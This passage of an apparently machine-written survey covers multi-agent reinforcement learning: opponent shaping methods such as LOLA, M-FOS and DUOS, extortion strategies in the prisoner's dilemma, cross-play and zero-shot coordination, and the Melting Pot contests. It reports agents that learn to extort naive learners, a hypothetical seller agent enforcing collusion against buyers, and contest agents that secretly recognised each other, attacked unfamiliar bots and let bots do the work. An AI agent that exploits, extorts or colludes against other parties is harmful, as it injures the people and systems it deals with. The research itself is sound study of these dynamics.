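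The simplest test of the method was a public goods game in which five players each decide whether to put 1 into a pool. The pool is tripled and shared equally, so each contribution returns only 0.6 to the player who made it, a loss of 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a free rider δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. When all the players used the method in experiments, they cooperated fully once δ reached 0.3, even when punishing was expensive. The method also raised the group's reward in four fairly simple grid worlds. Recognising harmful actions was essential to the method. When an untrained network did this instead, the total reward in a snow-clearing game fell from about 120 to 32.

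A lone punisher in the public goods game would need a fine above 0.4 to make contributing worthwhile for the others, so the fine of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues used in their main test would be enough. However, the punisher also lost 0.7 for each fine, so it would lose 2.8 a round by punishing four free riders. It would also have no reason to contribute, because nobody would punish it. When Tang and colleagues paired their agent with programs that always defected, it punished them often at first and then less and less. That limits its losses, but it also lets a rival escape punishment by never responding to it.

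The method also defines defection as whatever harms the punisher, which may differ from what harms the public. A seller trained this way would treat a competitor's price cut as defection, and the cooperation it enforced would be collusion against buyers.

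## Learners that exploit other learners

Punishment works on a learner because it changes which actions bring the most reward, and a partner can exploit the learner in the same way. A naive learner moves towards whichever actions are currently best rewarded, so a partner that controls those rewards can lead it to cooperate for very little in return. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer what another learner learns. Researchers first developed it to help learners escape mutual defection, but some of the same methods turned out to be good at exploitation.

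### Leading a naive learner

When both agents cooperate half the time in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each unit increase in a learner's probability of cooperating lowers its expected payoff by 1.5, and each unit increase in its partner's probability raises it by 3.5. If the partner remembers the last round, it can make its probability of cooperating higher by d when the learner has just cooperated than when the learner has just defected. Ignoring discounting, the learner's gradient is then −1.5 + 3.5d. When d exceeds 3/7, the gradient is positive, and the learner cooperates more because doing so raises its own payoff.

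How much the learner gains from cooperating depends on the partner's strategy. Tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection (d = 1), and both agents end up scoring 3 a round. A partner that answers cooperation with cooperation only 60 percent of the time, and always answers defection with defection, also leads the learner to cooperate every round, but the learner then averages 1.8 and the partner 3.8. The learner has no better policy against this partner, since always defecting would score 1 a round. Its weakness is that it treats the 60 percent rate as fixed, when refusing to cooperate might have led the partner to cooperate more often.

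### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores whatever the other player does. A player X that uses an extortion strategy against a player Y enforces

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is an extortion factor greater than 1. With χ = 3, X always gains three times as much over mutual defection as Y does.

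One strategy that achieves this with the payoffs above cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Y alone defected, 7/26 after X alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If Y always cooperates, X defects in 4 rounds out of 11 on average, and X scores 41/11 (about 3.73) while Y scores 21/11 (about 1.91). If Y always defects, both score 1. Extortion is therefore exploitation when it is most successful, because X gets more than the 3 from mutual cooperation and Y gets less. Their total in that case is 5.64, close to the 6 from mutual cooperation, so the exploitation would be hard to detect from the sum of rewards.

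A gradient learner learns to cooperate with the extortioner even if it starts by always defecting. When it cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1 in that round. In return it gets, on average, 7/13 of a round in which the extortioner cooperates while it defects. Such a round is worth 4 more than mutual defection, so the expected return is about 2.15. Press and Dyson did not prove that such a learner always ends in full cooperation, but it did in every numerical run they tried. A longer memory does not help the victim, because any strategy with a longer memory gets the same scores as some strategy that remembers one round. But as the extortion factor χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls towards 1, which leaves the victim with almost no reason to cooperate.

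Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with χ = 1. Fair reciprocity and extortion therefore differ only in degree, and a learner that can find one may also find the other.

A victim that understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will lower χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner can still change its strategy. A program that its developer froze after training cannot, so refusing gains the victim nothing, whether or not the developer intended this.

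### Looking one update ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* introduced the first widely used shaping method, known as LOLA. A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected reward after the partner's next update. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η₂, so that Δθ₂ = η₂∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's parameters. For small steps, this leads to the update

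θ₁ ← θ₁ + η₁∇₁V₁ + η₁η₂ (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first added term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second shapes the partner's learning and is the product of two factors. ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in each of the partner's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns. The product moves the agent towards policies that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

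Shaping needs memory to produce cooperation. If neither agent remembers anything in the prisoner's dilemma above, the second term is −(4 − p)η₂ before multiplying by the agent's own step size, where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. This term is negative because a partner gains more by defecting the more the agent cooperates, so a LOLA agent learns to defect even faster than a naive one.

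When the agent remembers its partner's last move, shaping can reverse the sign of the gradient. Suppose the agent has one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected, both starting at one half. The partner has no memory and also cooperates half the time. The ordinary gradient is −0.75 for both of the agent's probabilities. With η₂ = 0.1, shaping adds 1.05 to the first and subtracts 1.4 from the second, for totals of 0.3 and −2.15. The agent therefore becomes more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates and less likely to cooperate after the partner defects, which is a step towards tit-for-tat.

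The cooperative pairs described earlier consisted of two LOLA agents. In the same game, where a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3, a LOLA agent training with a naive learner averaged −1.28, and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both scored higher than two naive learners do when paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

LOLA requires its partner's parameters, rewards, learning rule and step size. A second version estimates the partner's policy from its observed moves, but still requires the partner's rewards and an assumed learning rule. That assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, since each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return.

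### Coin Game

Coin Game is the standard test of whether shaping works beyond payoff tables. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 3-by-3 grid on which red and blue coins appear at random. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Picking up every coin within reach is equivalent to defecting. If both agents do this equally well, each gains an average of 0.5 per coin from its own pickups and loses 0.5 from the other's, netting zero. Neither loses anything if both leave the other's coins alone. The agents have to learn to move, recognise colours and notice whether the other agent is leaving their coins alone.

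Naive policy-gradient learners trained together picked up coins regardless of colour. When two LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80 percent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When the agents had to estimate each other's policies, the figure fell to about 60 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* attributes the drop to errors in the estimated parameters. Many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so an agent cannot recover another's exact parameters by watching it.

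### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which plans over the partner's whole course of learning. It treats the learning process as a meta-game in which each step is a full episode of the original game. The state consists of both agents' current policies, the action is the shaper's policy for the next episode, and the reward is what the shaper earns in that episode. Between steps, the partner updates in its usual way. The shaper learns by ordinary trial and error to maximise its total reward over, for example, 100 episodes.

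M-FOS needs no formula for the partner's learning rule, because the shaper observes the rule's effects. In payoff-table games it observes the partner's policy after each episode, but in Coin Game it observes only past play. Training also requires partners that learn while playing with the shaper and restart their learning from scratch many thousands of times.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. A fixed extortion strategy could not have held the learner's average that low. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extorting and simply defecting, with the learner's updates always one step behind. When they replaced the naive learner with a partner that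 immediately found its best response to each new policy, M-FOS averaged −0.71 with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. LOLA had seemed hard to exploit in earlier tests, where an agent that anticipated LOLA's update gained nothing by it. M-FOS found the exploiting strategy with a genetic algorithm, but with PPO both agents averaged about −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation. A learner that seems hard to exploit may therefore only have been tested with too weak a search method.

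Whether a shaper learns to exploit or reciprocate depends largely on its training partners. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS usually exploits when it trains against naive learners and reciprocates when two M-FOS agents train to shape each other. To train two M-FOS agents together, Lu and colleagues started with naive partners and gradually replaced them with the other M-FOS agent. The pair ended up near tit-for-tat, with an average of −1.01. In Coin Game, M-FOS earned 44.26 against a PPO learner, which lost 24.62, and 20.56 when paired with another M-FOS agent.

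SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), simplifies the method by merging the two levels. A single network with memory plays the game and keeps its memory from one episode to the next, so it can detect how its partner is changing. It acts only on its own history and, once trained, doesn't need the partner's parameters or rewards.

### Advantage Alignment

A simpler kind of shaping adds one term to the policy gradient. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, work with advantages. An agent's advantage A_i(t) is the difference between the reward it can expect after the moves at time t and the average it could have expected in that state. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment uses

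A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁(k) ] A₂(t)

instead. The sum in brackets records how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent moves counting most. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at the present moment, and β sets the strength of the shaping.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and a move has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the bracket is 2, because the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, and the agent becomes more likely to make the move. If the bracket is −2, the modified advantage is −2.3, and the agent becomes less likely to make it. The effect is reversed for moves that harm the partner, so the agent learns to avoid harming a partner that has treated it well and to harm one that has not, even at some loss to itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced policies close to tit-for-tat.

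The method needs an estimate of the partner's advantages, so in practice the agent must know the partner's rewards. It does not need the partner's parameters, but it assumes that the partner acts to increase its own reward and is more likely to choose actions with higher value. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update can be rewritten in terms of similar products of advantages, given a technical condition on the partner's policy. They also proved that the shaping term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the shaping term has no effect on a pair that has completely settled there.

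*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which adds one such product for each partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Agents that learn to exploit naive learners have no obvious reason to cooperate with each other. If two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, one enforces s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) and the other enforces s_Y − 1 = 3(s_X − 1). Both equations can hold only if each player scores 1, the same as under mutual defection.

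Yet each extortioner gives the other a reason to cooperate, since the one that gives in would raise its own payoff from 1 to 1.91. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that this incentive leads shapers to cooperate. They tested the idea in three steps, using exact gradients in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. First, a shaper that started out always defecting learned to extort a naive learner. Two such extortioners then trained together and learned to cooperate. Finally, agents trained in a mixed group of shapers and naive learners cooperated reliably, whereas a group of shapers alone stayed in mutual defection.

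The naive learners are essential to this argument. By playing against them, a shaper learns that its behaviour changes what others do later, which gives it a reason to stop defecting unconditionally. Playing against other shapers pushes it from extortion towards fairness. In a group without naive learners, no agent can observe another learning, so none learns that its behaviour has this effect.

The payoffs still don't guarantee the outcome. If agents could only extort with χ = 3 or cooperate unconditionally, the payoffs would be 3.73 for extorting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1.91 for cooperating with an extorter and 1 for mutual extortion, the same order as in Chicken. One agent could then keep extorting indefinitely while the other kept cooperating. In the experiments both agents became more cooperative, but they began from similar positions and could adjust their policies gradually.

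The same account explains why LOLA agents that looked a few updates ahead cooperated, while those that looked many updates ahead earned little. Meulemans and colleagues froze one of the latter and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the new learner, so the agents in the original pair had been trying to extort each other, not simply defecting. When an agent looks only a few updates ahead, the partner it models stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper and resists extortion. Over many updates, the modeled partner turns into a naive learner that gives in, so the agent adopts an extortionate policy that doesn't work on its actual partner.

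Meulemans and colleagues also built a shaper called COALA-PG that needs only its own record of play across many episodes. A learner usually plays many games in parallel and averages over them before updating, so with B games a single move has only about 1/B of the effect on the next update that it would have with one game. COALA-PG's main innovation is to add up these small effects by crediting each move with later rewards across the whole batch. In a mixed group, its agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other without being told which kind of partner they faced. The same networks trained with M-FOS's update ended up defecting.

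COALA-PG agents showed a similar pattern in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game. Naive partners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents and fired at them less. The naive partners still earned more than they did against other methods, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples. Two COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly.

### A test without naive learners

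All these methods need partners that visibly update between episodes. Weis and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could produce the same pressures without such partners. Each agent's network had memory covering all 100 rounds of an episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

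To do well against random strategies, an agent has to work out what its partner is doing and adapt within the episode. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, but its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns more reward, much as a naive learner's does over many updates. This should allow the other learning agent to extort it. If each agent can extort the other, the mutual pressure should lead to cooperation.

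Over ten random seeds, the agents in the mixed pool came to cooperate, both with A2C and with a method that plans using a learned model of the game. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, and also when the random strategies remained but each agent received information identifying its partner at the start. The partners in the second case were just as varied as before, so cooperation seems to have depended on the agents having to infer whom they were facing.

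Weis and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps. An agent trained only on random strategies learned to adapt within an episode. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two of these extortioners moved towards cooperation when trained together. With A2C this last step was unstable, and some pairs later collapsed into mutual defection. The evidence for the full chain is therefore stronger for the planning method than for standard reinforcement learning, and all of it comes from the prisoner's dilemma.

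### The DUOS tournament

The methods described so far rely on update rules that people designed, or keep the learning inside a network trained for one game. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to serve as the update rule, and called the result DUOS. After each 20-round match, the network takes the agent's own record of play as input and changes the agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome. It has access to the partner's moves but not the partner's policy, rewards or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise an agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, starting from a random policy. At first, they gave 40 percent of the training weight to matches against copies of DUOS, 40 percent to naive learners and the rest to partners that nearly always cooperated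 or nearly always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit DUOS.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS and a naive learner each started by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the fiftieth match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 a round and the learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. DUOS therefore had to keep changing its behaviour to keep exploiting the learner, as M-FOS did, rather than rely on a fixed extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described.

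When two copies of DUOS played each other, they reached 99.8 percent mutual cooperation by the end. Pairs whose update rules came from separate training runs behaved similarly. This shows that one rule can exploit naive learners and still cooperate with rules trained the same way. But during training, Lee and colleagues had given both copies the average of their rewards, which turns self-play into a fully cooperative game, so the result is weaker evidence that purely selfish training would produce such a rule.

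Lee and colleagues then entered DUOS in tournaments against other methods in five games. Entrants that needed an update rule or shaping policy learned it in separate training, but the entrants could keep adapting to each other over 50 matches, or 16 episodes in Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings but still had the highest average score, 2.18 a round. This is possible because the score measures reward, not wins. Two agents that cooperate each get 3 a round, which is more than an agent gets by beating its opponent 2.1 to 1.3. The large gain against the naive learner helped, but DUOS would have led even without it.

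Most of the other shapers did badly against each other. M-FOS, SHAPER, a version of LOLA, and a version of POLA (a refinement of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022) averaged between 1.34 and 1.92 a round in these pairings, far below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Being able to shape a learner evidently does not ensure cooperation with a different kind of shaper.

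DUOS also had the best average over all five games, although it came third in Chicken and Coin Game and fifth in Stag Hunt. In Coin Game it did not shape its opponent, because the rule it had learned was almost identical to a plain policy gradient.

Lee and colleagues left two important competitors, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, out of the ranking because they could not reproduce the published results. Advantage Alignment had no released code for the prisoner's dilemma, and their reconstruction failed on all six seeds. LOQA, a related method that shapes its partner using estimates of the partner's action values, succeeded on one seed out of three with the published settings and on none with the released code. They also rebuilt COALA-PG, which had no released code either. Their version extorted naive learners as reported but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups. These failures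 may reflect missing details, but they are a reason for caution about how reliably the methods work when others implement them and, in COALA-PG's case, about the claim that mixed groups lead shapers to cooperate.

### When neither side gives way

Chicken is a harder test than the prisoner's dilemma because an agent committed to going straight does very well against a learner, which will swerve, but crashes into another agent with the same commitment. In Lu and colleagues' version, each driver scored −100 in a crash, and a driver who went straight while the other swerved scored 1. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, equivalent to crashing in about 86 percent of rounds, because after its first update each went straight to make the other swerve.

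Committing first also decided which agent won. M-FOS normally started with a random policy, which gave LOLA time to commit. M-FOS then gave way and received an average reward of −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

In the DUOS tournament's game of Chicken, both players scored 3 if they both swerved and 0 if they both went straight. If only one swerved, that player scored 1 and the other scored 4. DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, without retraining. The last row shows a version trained on Chicken.

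| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| DUOS trained on Chicken and M-FOS | 0.98 | 3.87 |

M-FOS and SHAPER kept going straight because they had trained only against naive learners, which swerve under pressure. DUOS did not yield either, so the agents deadlocked and mostly crashed, though each would have earned about 1 by swerving.

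Whether agents cooperate, exploit one another or deadlock depends mainly on which of them adapt and which partners they trained with. Exploitation is likely when one agent keeps adjusting to increase its own reward and the other can steer it or has committed to a demand. Cooperation is likely when both agents respond to each other and have trained with partners that resisted exploitation, as with two M-FOS agents trained together or two copies of DUOS. Deadlock is likely when two shapers that have trained only with compliant learners face each other, because neither has had reason to learn to give way. Developers who train their agents separately are at particular risk of deadlock, because a naive learner is the easiest training partner to build.

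Teaching an agent to yield has drawbacks too. The DUOS rule trained on Chicken swerved for M-FOS and earned 0.98 instead of 0.11. In a tournament without SHAPER, its average score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third of six because M-FOS and others gained more from its willingness to swerve. It also became much easier to exploit, as a new opponent trained against it could gain 0.885 more per round than tit-for-tat did, compared with 0.020 against the rule that refused to yield.

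## Agents that first meet after training

In the DUOS tournament, agents could keep adapting to each other over many matches. An agent whose developer froze it before release can't do this, so it has to play well with unfamiliar agents from the first move. Researchers test this ability by pairing agents from different training runs, which is called cross-play. Scores are often much lower than in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with. This happens even in fully cooperative games, where no agent gains by defecting, so a low cross-play score in a game with partly conflicting goals isn't by itself evidence that the conflict caused it.

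### How to read a cross-play matrix

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, both get nothing. A pair that trains together will usually settle on one of the nine better levers, and chance events early in training decide which. Three runs might end on lever 3, lever 7 and lever 3 again. Pairing every agent with a partner from every run gives this matrix:

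| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B | Partner from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run B (lever 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run C (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The other cells hold the scores with strangers, which average 0.33, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 0.67. No pair of strangers scores close to 0.33, though, because each pair either coordinates perfectly or fails completely. Over many runs, two strangers would match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11.

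If the game has two different roles, each run produces a policy for each role. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average the two ways of mixing runs A and B:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ],

where J is the expected shared reward and A₁ is run A's policy for the first role. They also point out that a badly trained run affects a whole row and column of the matrix, so a few weak runs can distort the average. In one of their settings, three runs out of eight were noticeably weaker than the rest.

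### Conventions that strangers don't share

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method that lets independently trained agents cooperate when they first meet, even though their developers agreed only on the method. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced the problem and a partial solution in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020).

Other-Play uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers that give a reward of 1 are interchangeable. Other-Play renumbers them at random for each agent in every training episode, so an agent that always picks "lever 3" matches its partner only one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is unique and keeps its label, so an agent that pulls it earns 0.9. Agents from separate runs therefore all learn to pull the tenth lever. They earn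 0.1 less than self-play agents do with their training partners, but 0.79 more than self-play agents do with strangers.

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, write the quantity that Other-Play maximises as

OP(π) = E_φ [ XP(π, φ(π)) ],

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π) is the same pair of policies with the labels changed. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance, and two solutions can be equally good without being symmetric. For example, matching on one action might pay 1 immediately and matching on another might pay 1 a step later. Swapping the two actions changes the rules of the game, but separate runs may still settle on different ones. Muglich and colleagues therefore search for relabellings that preserve the expected reward of well-trained policies, whether or not they preserve the rules. Other-Play produced better coordination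 between strangers with these relabellings than with the symmetries of the rules alone.

Much of the early work used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except its own and depends on the others for hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that might arise in training, where a hint about blue cards means "play your leftmost card". A new partner would take the hint literally. Hu and colleagues tested a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. This was a favourable case, because they had chosen the agent for its score with partners it had not trained with.

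Other-Play did less well with more players. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi averaged 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 when all three players came from different training runs. They averaged 12.18 in groups that included a program trained to imitate people. The paper's alternative method trains agents to interpret a move without assuming that the partner follows a convention, and it produced a much smaller gap between self-play and cross-play.

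### Agents that get lost

Agents can score poorly with strangers because they saw too few situations in training, even when no conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a guessing game. One agent sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button it presses, the number is even for one animal and odd for the other. The second agent sees the bulb and guesses the animal, so the two need no convention. Q-learners from ten separate runs still failed with strangers, because each guesser had learned only the bulbs that its own partner lit. A guesser trained with a partner that pressed random buttons was right with all of these strangers.

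Gessler and colleagues suspected the same problem in Overcooked, a popular test in which two agents share a kitchen and earn rewards for delivering soup. They trained ten PPO agents in the usual way, and ten more that began their practice episodes in situations recorded when agents from different runs played together. These agents still practised only with their own partners, so they could not agree on conventions with strangers. The average score with strangers rose from 59 to 140 in a kitchen called Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 in one called Forced Coordination, close to the self-play score of 200. Most of the original gap had therefore come from agents handling unfamiliar situations badly. The method is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it between rivals, who would have to let their agents play each other and share the recordings.

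Their new version, OvercookedV2, makes communication necessary. Agents see only part of the kitchen, and in many layouts only one of them can see which recipe to cook. In one layout, that agent can press a button to show its partner the recipe, but pressing it reduces their reward. Pairs trained together avoid this penalty by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. The table gives average scores for this layout. They can be negative because agents lose reward for delivering the wrong dish.

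| Training method | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play from recorded situations | 156 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a collection of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. It scored highest with unfamiliar partners in four of the six new layouts, but always far below what self-play agents earned with their own partners. Practising in recorded situations had nearly solved some of the original kitchens, but it was not enough in the new layouts. In the hardest layouts, the agents can't fall back on a button that carries a penalty, so they would need to work out a shared signal during the episode, using the reward for each delivery as feedback. None of the four methods produced agents that did this reliably.

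### Different seeds and different developers

Most cross-play tests pair runs of the same program with different random seeds. Rival developers would write their own programs, so these tests may be too easy. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues checked this by making 22 versions of a program that trains agents with Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. The versions differed in details such as neural network type, learning-rate schedule and discount factor. The researchers trained eight pairs with each version and discarded 11 versions whose agents did poorly even with their own partners.

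Among the remaining 11, strangers from the same version averaged 4.89 and strangers from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Pairing different seeds was therefore about as hard a test as pairing different implementations for Other-Play in this game. Ordinary self-play might give a different result, because Other-Play is meant to remove the arbitrary choices that small differences in code could affect. All the versions also came from one team and used the same learning algorithm, PPO. Most importantly, the test assumes that developers have agreed to use Other-Play. Agents built with different methods may work together much less well, as the shapers in the DUOS tournament did.

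Developers may train their agents on different versions of the same task. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) give the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers that meet after an earthquake. Each manufacturer would have built its own simulator, with its own errors. They found that agents trained by standard methods may coordinate poorly when their versions of the task differ slightly. Training on many imperfect versions of the task helped, but the developers had to know how their versions were likely to differ.

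### Melting Pot

A cross-play matrix needs only one score per cell in a fully cooperative game, but in a mixed-motive game each cell needs a score for each agent, because an average can hide exploitation. Evaluators also have to choose which unfamiliar partners to test an agent with, since one that does well among cooperators may do badly among defectors.

Melting Pot tests how trained agents behave with agents they have not met before. Its first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), has about 85 test scenarios. The agents under test train together in a simulated world, then stop learning and meet a "background population" of bots that Leibo and colleagues had trained separately to behave in particular ways. In the river-cleaning world, for instance, one bot cleans only when others do.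 The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots.

In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and have to keep cooperation going when a few unfamiliar bots arrive. In others, they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots' habits. In a third kind, every agent is a copy of a single tested agent, which reveals whether that agent relies on others to do a particular job. In one world based on chemical reactions, a group did well in training and with unfamiliar bots but badly when tested as copies of a single member, because some members had specialised.

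Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms in 21 worlds. Each agent learned either from its own reward or, except in zero-sum worlds, from the average reward of the group. Overall, the agents trained on group reward did worse in test scenarios with unfamiliar agents. The clearest cases were a stag hunt and a game in which players prefer different ways of coordinating. With two of the three algorithms, both kinds of agent earned similar rewards in training, but the agents trained on group reward scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperators in training, so they had not learned to protect themselves from defectors.

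The overall average is weaker evidence for this explanation, because some of the agents trained on group reward were already doing badly in training. Learning from a group's average reward is hard in itself, since an agent can't easily tell whether its own actions raised the average. In the river-cleaning world, by contrast, only agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random. The bots also usually earned more when they met agents trained on group reward. An owner who cares only about its own agents' earnings could therefore prefer a different training method from a regulator who cares about everyone's.

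### A contest that rewarded the wrong skill

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that used Melting Pot to compare methods from many teams. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which covered 51 unseen scenarios in four worlds, and eight of them beat the best earlier method. The contestants had practised on 22 public scenarios, and Trivedi and colleagues later suspected that the unseen ones were too similar to these.

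The winning entry did not learn. Its programmers wrote separate rules for each world, including ways for their agents to recognise each other. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says that in a world about claiming territory, the agents began by turning and firing in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they treated it as a stranger and tried to attack it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a recording in which two agents from one entry eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory. The appendix describes another recording, from the river-cleaning world, where some bots clean if they see someone else cleaning. The contestants' agents lined up to identify each other, got the bots to start cleaning, and then ate apples while the bots worked.

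Such agents cooperate well with each other and exploit or attack everyone else, and the contest rewarded this because it counted only the contestants' own returns. High-scoring entries often left the bots with low scores, especially entries that used hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the contest should have ranked teams separately in each world and included their effect on the bots.

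*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among entries that did learn. The analysis used labels for the cooperative skills each scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, it estimated a chance of success θ_j for each skill and a base rate ρ. The predicted score is the product of one factor per skill, θ_j if the scenario requires the skill and ρ if it doesn't. Higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher ρ, so they gained much of their advantage where the labelled skills weren't needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions.

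The estimates for individual skills are rough. Some skills were needed in only a few scenarios, and several labels always appeared together. Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any that were not associated with lower scores. For several entries, the labels predicted performance poorly. Even so, the analysis and the recordings both suggest that a high average score with strangers can reflect general competence, or skill at exploiting them, as much as an ability to cooperate.

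### The Concordia contest

A successor contest used agents built on language models. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code that managed each agent's memory and generated the prompts for the model.

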